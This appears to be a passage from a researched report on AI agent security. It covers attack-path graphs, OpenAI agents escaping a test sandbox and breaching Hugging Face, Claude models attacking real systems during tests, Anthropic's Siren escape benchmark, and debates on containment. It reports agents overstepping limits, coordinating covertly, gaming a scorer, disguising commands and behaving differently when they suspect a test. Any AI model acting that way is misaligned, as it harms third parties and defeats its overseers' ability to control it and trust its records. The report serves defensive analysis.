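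A bill of materials can also be formally complete but contain little useful information. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, generated bills for 97,940 public models with more than 100 downloads. Every required field was present, but the fields for known limitations, safety risks and meaningful descriptions were often weak or empty. The generator extracts what a model's publisher has written, so it can't supply a warning that the publisher left out.

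### From separate settings to dangerous paths

The simplest checks compare each setting with a rule. For example, Microsoft tests whether an AI service has a private network address, restricts incoming connections, and uses identities that the cloud provider manages. Palo Alto Networks lets companies add their own rules.

Rules that look at one thing at a time can miss dangerous combinations. *AI Native Asset Intelligence* (2026) says that findings judged in isolation give a partial and often misleading picture of security. More advanced products therefore join their records into a graph, in which an arrow, or edge, means that one thing can reach or use another. The graph for the support agent contains this path:

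```
internet → support agent → shared account → customer database
```

Each part passes its own checks. The company meant the agent to be public, and the agent stores no customer data. Only the company's own programs use the shared account, and nobody can log in to it from outside. The database is closed to the internet and accepts only approved accounts. But a stranger who hijacks the agent with a message could make it read the database through the shared account and put customers' addresses in its reply.

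Removing any of the three edges would break the path. The costs below are invented and count working days in the first year.

| Edge to remove | Repair | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Internet → support agent | Take the agent off the website and have staff answer the questions | 200 days |
| Support agent → shared account | Give the agent its own account, which can only look up delivery dates | 3 days |
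| Shared account → customer database | Restrict the shared account, then change and test the billing and reporting programs | 12 days |

The cheapest repair is to stop the agent from using the shared account. A hijacked agent could still reveal delivery dates, but not addresses.

A second path could change the answer. Suppose the support agent can also call a refund tool that uses the shared account, and an attacker could make that tool read any record. Giving the agent its own account would then leave this route open:

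```
internet → support agent → refund tool → shared account → customer database
```

If creating a separate account for the refund tool takes 4 days, closing both routes takes 3 + 4 = 7 days, which is still less than the 12 days needed to restrict the shared account. With two more tools like it, the total would be 3 + (3 × 4) = 15 days, and restricting the shared account would be quicker. In general, the company needs the set of edges that takes the least total time to remove and includes at least one edge from every dangerous path. Mathematicians call this a minimum cut, and standard algorithms can find it quickly even in large graphs. Estimating the time for each change is harder, because somebody has to know which programs the change would break.

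A graph can contain more than permissions. *AgentLens* (2026) maps an agent's components, then adds weaknesses from public databases and security reports, weaknesses that code scanners find in the agent, and the agent's guardrails. *ATAG* (2025) gives an algorithm that finds complete paths through a graph of attack steps and calculates each path's risk.

The product described in Microsoft's *New era of agents new era of posture* (2026) can display a path from an internet-facing API, through an agent, to sensitive data. It also gives extra weight to coordinators, since a hijacked coordinator can misdirect every agent beneath it, and to agents exposed to prompt injection. If an agent is highly autonomous and exposed to prompt injection, Microsoft recommends adding human approval, which leaves the path in place but makes a person responsible for part of it. Palo Alto Networks ranks fixes by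 how sensitive the data is.

### Later changes and repairs

An attack path can open long after a careful first review. The six agencies' guidance describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. The organisation checks the agent's permissions only when it is first deployed, and other agents gradually come to trust its output. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve payments while the logs look normal.

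Comparing repeated scans can reveal changes to an agent's settings. Microsoft stores successive snapshots of each agent's settings, so a security team can look for new tools or wider access. But an inventory can include agents whose settings haven't been assessed. Microsoft's inventory page lists agents made with Copilot Studio, one of its tools for building agents, but doesn't manage their posture. Security staff have to search a separate database for that.

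Every finding then needs an owner and a deadline. *Control 1.24* gives organisations 72 hours to close a critical path that involves a customer-facing agent, seven days for an agent shared by a team and 30 days for a personal one. These deadlines seem sensible, but 15% of respondents in the survey of 228 professionals didn't know who was responsible when an agent did something unwanted. Findings in those organisations may not reach anyone who can fix them.

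Old agents are often the easiest to fix. Only 21% of organisations in the survey of 418 professionals had a formal process for retiring agents, and an agent that nobody has retired may keep its credentials for years. If it no longer does useful work, the company can delete it and all its edges and lose almost nothing.

A repair may also take effect later than the graph shows. The six agencies warn that some systems check permissions only when they start. If Dana's company withdrew the support agent's access while such a system was running, the next scan could show the path as closed even though an attacker could still use it until somebody restarted the agent.

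### What the graph leaves out

An agent's permissions show what it could do, which may be very different from what it will do. An inventory would have shown that the gym-booking agent could change bookings, as any booking agent must, but not that it would book classes further ahead than the rules allowed (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). Patel recommends recording which data each agent uses as well as which data it is allowed to use. This would help to identify unnecessary permissions, but past behaviour is a weak guide to what a hijacked agent will do.

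The graph also has no edge for a flaw that nobody has discovered. If an undiscovered bug in the database software let any program on the company's network read the data, the graph would still show access only for approved accounts. Known flaws accumulate quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds* reports that the security vendor Reco counted about 29 new vulnerabilities a month in agents and other language-model tools from January 2025. Most won't affect any given company, but a person or program has to check each one against the inventory.

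A security team can have too many findings to know where to start. Reco says that 62% of agents combine command execution, file access and outgoing network connections. That combination is dangerous, but a rule that flagged it would flag most agents. Tenable's *AI security posture management (AI-SPM)* promises to rank findings by the sensitivity of the AI system, how easily an attacker could exploit the weakness and the effect on the business. The ranking depends on accurate inputs, so if the inventory wrongly labels the customer database as test data, the path to it will end up near the bottom of the list.

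Finally, posture tools need broad access. Agent Detector runs on each laptop under SYSTEM, a very powerful Windows account. Microsoft tells customers to change permissions in their Amazon cloud accounts so its AI posture features can work there. An attacker who took over a posture tool might gain its access, along with a map of the dangerous paths the company hasn't fixed yet.

A company can limit this risk by letting the scanner read settings but not change them, and by making repairs through a separate account. Collecting less data also limits the risk. For example, Agent Detector records that a secret key exists but not its value, and it doesn't read prompts or conversations.

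### Evidence that it prevents harm

No independent study seems to have measured how much harm AI-SPM prevents. The evidence is mostly product descriptions, vendors' surveys and small technical tests, such as Canale and Soulis's test of their own tool. The surveys show that the problem is real, because companies have unknown agents and excessive permissions, but they don't show that companies with AI-SPM have fewer incidents.

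The closest expert comment is about security standards for agents in general. In Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* (2026), Sanmi Koyejo, who leads Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab, says no large long-term studies have compared incident rates between organisations that use detailed technical frameworks and those that rely on broader governance. He thinks the field is too young for such a comparison.

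Detection is hard to test because companies keep their systems private and use products from many vendors. *Open Security Benchmark* proposes a shared artificial company and questions about it whose correct answers are known, starting with questions about identities. The benchmark tests AI agents that investigate security posture, so its results wouldn't directly measure the products on sale.

A buyer can run a smaller test. *Control 1.24* advises firms to check that the tool detects at least one expected path under test conditions, such as a public AI service connected to sensitive data. Dana's company could plant ten such paths using fake customer records, add some similar-looking but harmless combinations, and count how many of each the tool flags. It could also time how long each planted path stays open, to test the people who make the repairs as well as the software.

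To measure how much harm the tool prevents, the company would need to compare departments with and without it. The company could give the tool to half its departments first and count incidents in both halves, but serious incidents may be so rare that one company would learn little from a year of results.

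## How containment has held up in tests and incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of the company's test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Companies seldom publish much about such failures, but OpenAI released a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research released 91 pages on the agents' behavior the same day, according to Fortune (2026).

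### How OpenAI meant to isolate its agents

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran it without the filters that block dangerous hacking work in its products, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. The sandbox therefore had to contain the agents with little help from other safeguards.

Each run got its own container, with tools such as a command line, Python and a way to install packages. OpenAI controlled the network separately from the container, and the network rules varied with the type of work. Agents got libraries from Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog. OpenAI hosted it internally so that containers wouldn't have to contact public registries. For some types of work, agents could also read web pages through a second service, WebCache, under central controls.

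Artifactory served the same purpose as the package proxy on the login agent's allowlist and, like that proxy, effectively let agents reach the internet. OpenAI had also given many agents the same credential for Artifactory, and agents could read what others had written there. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) adds that Artifactory doesn't separate its users' activity. Agents could see which packages others were installing before any of them tried to contact another.

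### Two months of warnings

On 8 May, during a training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using Google Drive files that it couldn't reach. OpenAI hadn't meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to reach the files through Artifactory, failed, and left a stray file there. Four days later, an agent in a similar position left a note in Artifactory on purpose, asking any other agent that had one of its missing files to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. Their shared credential already let them write to Artifactory, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw.

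By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed both an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. Artifactory stayed in service, and a month later agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over it.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert because something in the research environment was scanning the network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.

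The agents carried on for another week, until their traffic caused an Artifactory outage late on 4 July. Responders then found the administrator takeover. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and told JFrog about the flaw. The rebuilt service had no shared credential for new work and blocked the routes the agents had used. But the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or how much it mattered.

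OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. The repairs had fixed specific flaws but left Artifactory with a route to the outside, so the agents only needed to find another flaw.

OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The alert of 27 June supports Axios' account. Staff had already traced it to its cause, so they didn't need hindsight to see that the agents were outside their limits.

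### What 1,200 agents did with a message board

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, and each was supposed to be isolated from the rest. About 1,200 of them found a new message board in Artifactory, where agents wrote messages in folder names. Creating a folder took only the permissions an agent needed to install packages. Lampson's storage channels worked similarly.

More than 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message. By 13 July, the 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. In the simple model of how instructions spread, the board raised the number of contacts per agent, because every agent that found it could contact all the others.

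Broken tasks seem to have caused much of this. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason more were more likely to take part.

The two reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR says the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test's automatic scorer worked. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret strings they were supposed to capture. But they believed the scorer would read their records and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw, so they looked for ways to fool it.

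METR, whose investigators examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, gives a more specific explanation. According to METR, OpenAI hadn't set up the check the agents expected, so the agents could have submitted the strings and passed without attacking anybody.

On 9 July, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its container and tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. The agent then escaped, in the strict sense of the word, by exploiting Artifactory, which those controls had to let it use.

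Once outside, agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed, including 14 in one public dataset. Using these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software, they ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained the equivalent of administrator access to a group of connected servers. They went from running code on one server to controlling machines in several groups in less than 13 hours.

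Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July, an alert led responders to agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. One group had used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container running Artifactory and take over the host machine. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them.

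Also on 19 July, agents running a different model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator rights. Discarding the earlier agents' sandboxes couldn't have removed this material, because it was in a service the agents shared.

### How far the two reports can be checked

METR's investigation was independent but narrow. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, and there was so much material that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

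The scope excluded the earlier training incidents, the later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. METR also didn't see OpenAI's report before publication. There is therefore outside support for the number of agents and their behaviour in July, but the account of the missed warnings comes mostly from OpenAI. That account is fairly credible because it is unflattering, but OpenAI chose which warnings to describe.

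The reports also leave some doubt about whether the agents' records are reliable. METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands as other commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if those logs are separate from the record the agents altered. Any company that monitors agents through transcripts should have the harness write them where the agent can't reach them.

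### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first blocked ExploitGym, removed Artifactory from the research sandboxes and required every workload there to run in a microVM. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack, along with models derived from it.

OpenAI's longer-term plan covers indirect routes to the internet as well as direct ones. High-risk work may use only one shared service to reach the internet, a controlled cache. Two separate layers enforce the network limits, one at the sandbox and one around the whole cluster of machines, and technical controls are meant to prevent a compromised service from changing its own limits. OpenAI is also adding tripwires that agents have no legitimate reason to touch, and is using its own models to look for gaps.

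The most useful change may be procedural. Monitors that read the models' reasoning and actions now alert staff, with a goal of doing so within 30 minutes, and the most severe alerts page somebody at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. This makes pausing the default, whereas on 27 June the test would continue unless somebody decided to stop it.

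OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. In preliminary tests, the command reviewer in Codex would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI examined. Using Codex's normal harness and instructions made agents over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task.

OpenAI got these results by looking back at an incident it had already studied, so a new kind of attack could be harder to detect. The results also don't show how staff would have responded to the warning, and in June the test continued even though the monitoring worked.

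### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs, in three incidents, in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a secret string. The environment belonged to Irregular, a company that runs such tests for AI developers. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, so Claude had not escaped containment.

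In the first incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the practice machine, found the real company online and attacked it instead. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. The model eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but carried on.

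In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public registry, expecting the fictional company's machines to install it. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so before the registry removed it. One was a malware scanner at a security firm, and Claude used credentials stolen from it to get further into that firm's systems. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines gave the year as 2026.

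An unreleased research model caused the third incident. After failing to reach its target, it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the system was real. Anthropic sees this as consistent with newer models behaving better, but cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

The prompt made matters worse because it wrongly stated that the agents could not reach any third party's server, which removed their normal reason to be careful. A false description of a sandbox can therefore lead a model to treat real damage as part of the exercise.

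Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. This is easy to misread as the chance that Claude escapes from a sandbox, but it measures something else:

- No boundary was in force on the route that Claude took, so the runs say nothing about how often it could defeat one.
- The total includes every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, not just those with a usable open connection and a reason to look beyond the practice target. If only 600 runs had met those conditions, a number invented for illustration, the rate among them would be 1 in 100.
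- The six are runs in which Claude broke into a real system. A run in which it merely browsed the internet wouldn't count.
- Four of the six came from the same exercise, so they are closer to one accident repeated four times than to four separate ones.

The count was also incomplete. Anthropic later explained that it had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, and that the search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. It found these runs in August while assembling records for METR. Among them was a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. *A New Claude‘s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* (Paganini, 2026) attributes all four incidents to the same misconfiguration.

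The connection had therefore been open, at least at times, for about six months before anyone noticed. The two affected organisations that Anthropic first reached hadn't detected the intrusions either. Anthropic says it could have found the problem sooner by checking every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs during the tests or reviewing them more thoroughly afterwards. *Permission Denied* automated the check of internet routes.

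Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values. That explanation fits the open connection, but it fits Opus 4.7's behaviour less well, because the model kept attacking after recognising that its target was a real company.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) says Google and Meta have also reported agents "going rogue". It uses the same phrase for models that misbehave in a staged test, so it doesn't establish that a sandbox failed at either company.

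### Siren

The incidents show what agents did after finding a way out, but not how often they would take one. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, November 2026) describes a test that Anthropic built to measure this. Siren gives models a routine job in a sandbox with an easy way out and records whether they take it. It doesn't tell them to break out, whereas SandboxEscapeBench does.

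The researchers built 26 weakened sandboxes, with designs that include Linux namespaces, Docker containers, gVisor and virtual machines (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*). Each has a misconfiguration or a publicly known flaw that is easy to find, because the researchers wanted to test the model's choices more than its skill. As in SandboxEscapeBench, all of them run inside a stronger outer sandbox.

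A scenario combines one of these sandboxes with three other elements:

- **A task,** usually ordinary system maintenance. Some tasks are impossible to finish from inside the sandbox.
- **A lure outside the sandbox,** such as an important file, a credential or an imitation of an internet service, which would help with the task.
- **A temptation,** which is wording that asks the model to search thoroughly, stresses what is at stake or adds urgency.

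The texts used to tempt the agents to leave never give them permission to do so. According to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026), the researchers had Claude write and test these texts, and AI judges rejected any that seemed unrealistic or that authorised leaving.

Siren has more than 1,700 scenarios, and the researchers ran six Claude models on them without the safeguards in Anthropic's products. They separately measured whether the model looked at, accessed or tried to access something beyond the sandbox, which counted as reaching outside; whether it used the lure; and whether that use was misaligned, meaning that no reasonable reading of the scenario would allow it.

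The table separates the four recent models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2) from two older ones.

| Measure | Four recent models | Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reached outside | 21–32% | Considerably higher |
| Misaligned use | 0.6–1.6% | 12.7% and 25.8% |
| Voiced a suspicion of being tested | 43–67% | 29% and 36%, order not specified |
| Reached outside, with rules stated | About 2% or less | Nearly a quarter for Mythos 5 |
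| Misaligned use, with all three safeguards | 0% | 0% and 0.1% |

If each model ran about 1,700 scenarios once, the recent models misused the lure in roughly 10 to 27 of them and Mythos 5 in about 440. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes a typical case in which the agent reads a credential outside the sandbox and uses it to run a command, convinced that its task allows this. The researchers take such cases as a sign that the model puts its task ahead of security. The agents that damaged SaaStr's and PocketOS's databases seem to have acted in much the same way.

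The first row is harder to interpret because it includes models that only looked, which may seem reasonable to an agent told to search everywhere. The researchers reran the scenarios with different parts of the tempting text removed. According to Head Topics' *Anthropicが「わざとセキュリティの甘いサンドボックスにAIを配置して行動を観察する」というセキュリティ評価手法「Siren」について解説*, the wording about searching and permissions may have prompted models to reach outside. Some of the 21–32% may therefore reflect obedience to a broad instruction. An operator can respond by telling an agent where to search.

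### Rules, reports and command checks

The researchers tried three safeguards. The first added a description of the sandbox and six rules to the model's instructions. The rules forbid the agent from reading the host machine's files outside its workspace, using credentials unrelated to the task or sending data to unapproved destinations. They also tell it to stop and report if it lacks access it needs.

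With these instructions, models reached outside 68% to 96% less often. Mythos 5 still did so in nearly a quarter of scenarios, and even a 68% reduction implies a rate of about three-quarters without the rules. Written rules clearly help with models that are inclined to follow them, but Mythos 5 still ignored them too often for an operator to depend on them.

This result does not contradict Anthropic's real incidents, where the instructions also described the environment. Siren's description was accurate and its rules specified where the model must not go, whereas the description in the incidents was false and set no limits on where to look for the flag.

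The second safeguard was a tool for reporting a hole in the sandbox to the people who run it. This lowered the share of scenarios in which models reached outside the sandbox by 7 to 33 percentage points. When models also had a tool to check whether another model had already reported the hole, the recent models reached outside in 1.1% to 10% of scenarios. A report also lets somebody repair the sandbox for the next agent, which a refusal alone doesn't do. A reporting tool might also help with tasks like ExploitGym's unsolved ones, because an agent that can report a task as broken has an alternative to looking for a way round it.

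The third safeguard was auto mode, Claude Code's command classifier. With all three in place, five models had no misaligned use, and Mythos 5 had it in 0.1% of scenarios, or about two in 1,700.

A score of zero in n independent trials means the true rate is probably below 3/n, which here is 3/1,700, or about 0.18%. The real uncertainty is larger because the scenarios reuse 26 sandboxes and so aren't independent. Anthropic also used Siren to tune auto mode, so the classifier may do better on these scenarios than on ones it hasn't seen. An outside team could settle this by testing the classifier in new sandboxes.

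### Do the models know it is a test?

In 67% of scenarios, Sonnet 5.5 voiced a suspicion that it was being tested. The four recent models were more suspicious than the two older ones and behaved much better. This is what one would expect if models behave well because they think they are being watched. If so, Siren's low rates are a poor guide to what they do unobserved.

Another, more innocent explanation is that training models not to cross boundaries might make them both more careful and more likely to recognise a scenario about boundaries. Anthropic says it can't tell which explanation is right. It credits some of the improvement to such training but says this doesn't fully explain Mythos 5.2's improvement, since that model's use of outside resources fell during reinforcement learning.

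In Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 decided that it was in a simulation and did more damage because it thought the real victims were simulated. Suspecting a test can make a model more careful if it expects the testers to judge its conduct, or less careful if it thinks nothing around it is real. Neither effect is a substitute for a model that behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test.

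### Why Siren's rates don't describe ordinary use

Anthropic says the rates don't estimate how often its models misbehave in practice. In ordinary work, most sandboxes presumably lack an easy way out, and most tasks don't place something useful just beyond it. Siren supplies both every time. A rough estimate for ordinary use would be

P(misuse) = P(hole) × P(lure) × P(misuse, given both)

Siren measures only the last term. If, to use two invented figures, 1 sandbox in 100 has a hole the agent can find and 1 task in 20 offers a lure, then Siren's highest rate for a recent model, 1.6%, gives 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.016, or 8 in a million. At that rate, a company that ran a million tasks a year would expect about eight cases.

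The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The safeguards that Siren switched off should lower the rate in products, but a model that doesn't suspect a test might misbehave more. The first term can also grow without any change to the sandbox, because a more capable model would find holes that a weaker one overlooks. Siren's results can't show how fast that term is growing, because its holes are easy to find by design.

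杨 reports Anthropic's warning that none of these safeguards replaces configuring the sandbox correctly and fixing its flaws. One reason is that doing so directly lowers the first term in the formula, whether or not the model suspects it is being tested.

### The incidents compared

The table divides the OpenAI case into stages because a different boundary failed at each one. The defences in the last column are inferred from the published accounts, and the companies haven't established that these would have worked.

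| Incident | Boundary that failed or was missing | Signal missed | Defence that could have stopped it (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI training runs, May 2026 | Nothing kept agents apart inside Artifactory, and a flaw in it gave them the internet | An internal team saw the message board and forbidden internet access around 26 May | Separate package access for each agent, through a proxy limited to named registries |
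| Takeover of Artifactory, 26 June to 5 July | Artifactory's check on who was an administrator | The alert of 27 June, which staff traced to ExploitGym | A rule that pauses a test until somebody has explained the alert |
| Agents' route to the internet, 8 to 13 July | Network controls stopped direct connections but not those relayed by Artifactory | The takeover found on 5 July, and the message board behind it | Removing Artifactory's route to the internet before resuming tests |
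| Hugging Face's systems, 11 to 13 July | The separation between servers that process users' datasets and the rest of production | Working user credentials in a public dataset | Searching for exposed credentials, and giving each server only narrow ones |
| OpenAI's own systems, 19 July | A container that shared a kernel with a known flaw | Key material left in readable storage by earlier agents | Prompt kernel updates, a separate kernel, and new keys after every compromise |
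| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | None in force; the internet connection was open | The model's own reasoning that its target was real | Probing for internet access before each run |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | The same | The model's reasoning that publishing the package could be a real attack | The same probe, or live monitoring that pauses a run when it opens accounts on outside services |
| Anthropic, research model | The same | A scan of about 9,000 outside targets | The same probe, or an alert on unusual numbers of outgoing connections |
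| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6, January 2026 | The same | Records of internet access that nobody examined until August | The same probe, plus a complete list of which runs had internet access |

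## Arguments over whether containment is enough

Most of the defences that might have stopped the incidents of 2026, such as separate credentials, narrow network routes and quick software updates, were standard advice long before language models could run commands. Some engineers conclude that a properly built system would contain today's agents. Others expect the next agent to find a flaw in that system too, or to do damage with access its owner gave it on purpose.

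### The case for sound engineering

Horatau (2026) makes the strongest version of the engineers' case in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*. He calls the incident "a major security operational failure rather than an AI capability result". In his view, separate containers achieved little because every agent could reach Artifactory, many of them through the same login.

Horatau adds that security engineers have struggled with sandboxes for more than 30 years. The makers of modern sandboxes, such as those in web browsers, assume that an attacker will eventually get through, so they add further defences and monitoring to limit the damage.

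OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox through a proxy. Coder's chief executive, writing in TechRadar, calls the escape a red herring because so many sandboxes are easy to break out of. He considers a proxy, which is a program, a weaker barrier than one enforced at a lower level of the system.

To rely on containment alone, an operator would have to accept four premises:

1. The failures so far came from avoidable design faults.
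2. Known methods prevent such faults.
3. Operators will apply those methods.
4. The powers that the agent is permitted to use are harmless.

Neither writer defends all four. Horatau's complaint is that OpenAI didn't apply the known methods, and his advice assumes that some sandboxes will fail.

### Faults, methods and operators

The record largely supports the claim that the faults were avoidable. Anthropic's open connection was clearly a mistake. Green points out that when OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in July, it didn't patch a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks, and agents later used that flaw.

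Unknown flaws are harder to fit into this account. Green notes that the agents first reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in the only exit they were allowed to use. OpenAI couldn't have patched flaws that nobody had reported, but it could have limited what the agents reached through them by letting Artifactory contact only a few named registries.

Horatau's title also claims more than his argument supports. He says the agents' achievements depended on both the model and its environment, which makes the incident partly an AI story. A shared package service is a modest risk when the programs using it only install packages, but a serious one when thousands of persistent agents are looking for a way round an obstacle.

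Outsiders can't fully check these judgements. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), James Mickens, who led the work on Guillotine, says the companies' explanations are plausible but the public doesn't know enough to verify them. Coder's chief executive tried to score OpenAI's test environment from public disclosures and mostly couldn't. He tentatively gave its network boundary, which had failed, a 2. That is the scheme's passing mark for that layer, so a buyer who followed the scheme would have accepted the boundary.

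The claim that known methods work also needs qualifying. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a security firm's test in which an OpenAI model built for security work broke out of an ordinary virtual machine three times, partly through previously unknown flaws, but failed to escape from Firecracker. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier endorsed the conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough.

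The Firecracker result favours the engineers, since Firecracker's designers deliberately kept the exposed code small. But Trail of Bits thinks the model might have succeeded with more time, and one failed attempt is weak evidence of how often others would succeed. Known methods can reduce the number of undiscovered flaws and the damage each one allows, but they can't show that none remain.

The premise about operators is the weakest of the first three. Axios reported that OpenAI missed several warnings, and Anthropic's connection stayed open for months. Both companies have more money and expertise than most businesses that run agents. Mickens says that even in 2025, some people told his group it was guarding against "a sci-fi eventuality".

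An engineer can reply that the answer to careless operators is to improve them and keep containment. Coder's chief executive proposes a system modelled on his account of the American nuclear industry: automatic shutdown at the equipment, on-site safety officers who can intervene, and an outside body that mainly audits both. He puts automation first because nothing else is fast enough.

Safer defaults would also help, because nobody has to remember to switch them on. But even if containment would work when everyone did it properly, a company deciding what to allow its agents to do needs to know whether it works as its own staff practice it.

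### Access that the user has handed over

Even a flawless sandbox wouldn't stop an agent from doing harm with the permissions it has. *So, you want to run OpenClaw?*, from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, gives the example of a hijacked agent with full access to a mailbox. Like the email assistant in Meta's Rule of Two, this agent can forward the user's emails through a connection that the sandbox allows.

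The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) describes a coding agent as an insider because of its access and abilities, whatever its intentions. This description fits both an agent that an attacker has taken over and one that bypasses a control to finish its task. Exame (2026) reports a related warning in Anthropic's documentation for managed agents that permission to connect to a site covers the whole site, and the agent may use it for operations that nobody had in mind.

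Engineers have good replies here too. The owner can restrict what the agent may send, and a service can delay deletions, as Railway now does. These measures apply to the account itself, so they would help even without a sandbox. The fourth premise is therefore false as it stands, because somebody has to make the powers less harmful.

Every such restriction may make an agent less useful. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who wrote that a system from which no information could leak would be "impossible, or at least pointless". An agent has to affect something outside its sandbox to be useful.

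Removing the leftover cloud credential from Dana's login agent doesn't make the agent less useful, because the bug fix never needed it. But blocking the package registry rules out fixes that require a new library, and blocking pushes means that Dana has to copy every change out by hand. Safety and usefulness start to conflict only after a company has removed access that nobody needs, and many companies haven't done that yet.

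Companies are mostly under pressure to give agents more access. Thoughtworks restricts OpenClaw on its own managed systems, but doubts it could do so indefinitely if such agents prove as productive as their advocates claim. Anthropic writes in *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) that a year earlier it would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine there, and the company says it has made its developers more productive. A sandbox that was once adequate may stop being so as an agent's permissions grow.

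### Better attackers and wider failures

Critics of containment also argue that the boundary must withstand models that keep improving. CoSAI cites a test in which Claude Mythos Preview reproduced known software vulnerabilities on its first attempt in about 83% of 1,507 tasks. Reproducing a known flaw is easier than finding a new one, but CoSAI says the model has also found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

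Defenders can use these models too, and they have the advantage of being able to search their own code before an agent runs and to remove a feature instead of making it safe. OpenAI's plan after the Hugging Face incident includes regular automated security testing. But an attacker may need only one usable flaw, while the defender has to find the flaw, fix it and install the fix everywhere. Whether better models help attackers or defenders more will therefore depend partly on how quickly organisations install updates, and OpenAI's own record on this in July was poor.

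The other worry is that one failure can spread. Krebs on Security (2026) describes an attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant, that began outside any sandboxes its users had, with a prompt injection against the agent Cline's makers used to sort incoming reports. The attack left thousands of systems running a copy of OpenClaw that had full access to the machine and that their owners hadn't agreed to install.

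Self-replicating injections could spread in a similar way, though Green notes that nobody has seen one outside tests. Engineers would answer that a company can keep the agent that reads strangers' reports away from anything the company releases to customers. That would limit many attacks of this kind. But customers can't make that change, so their safety depends partly on how well the supplier contains its agents.

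### The impossibility argument

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that perfect containment is impossible even in principle. It calls a machine containable if some control strategy prevents it from acting when there is reason to predict harm to humans, and allows it to act otherwise. The second condition is important because it rules out strategies that block safe programs.

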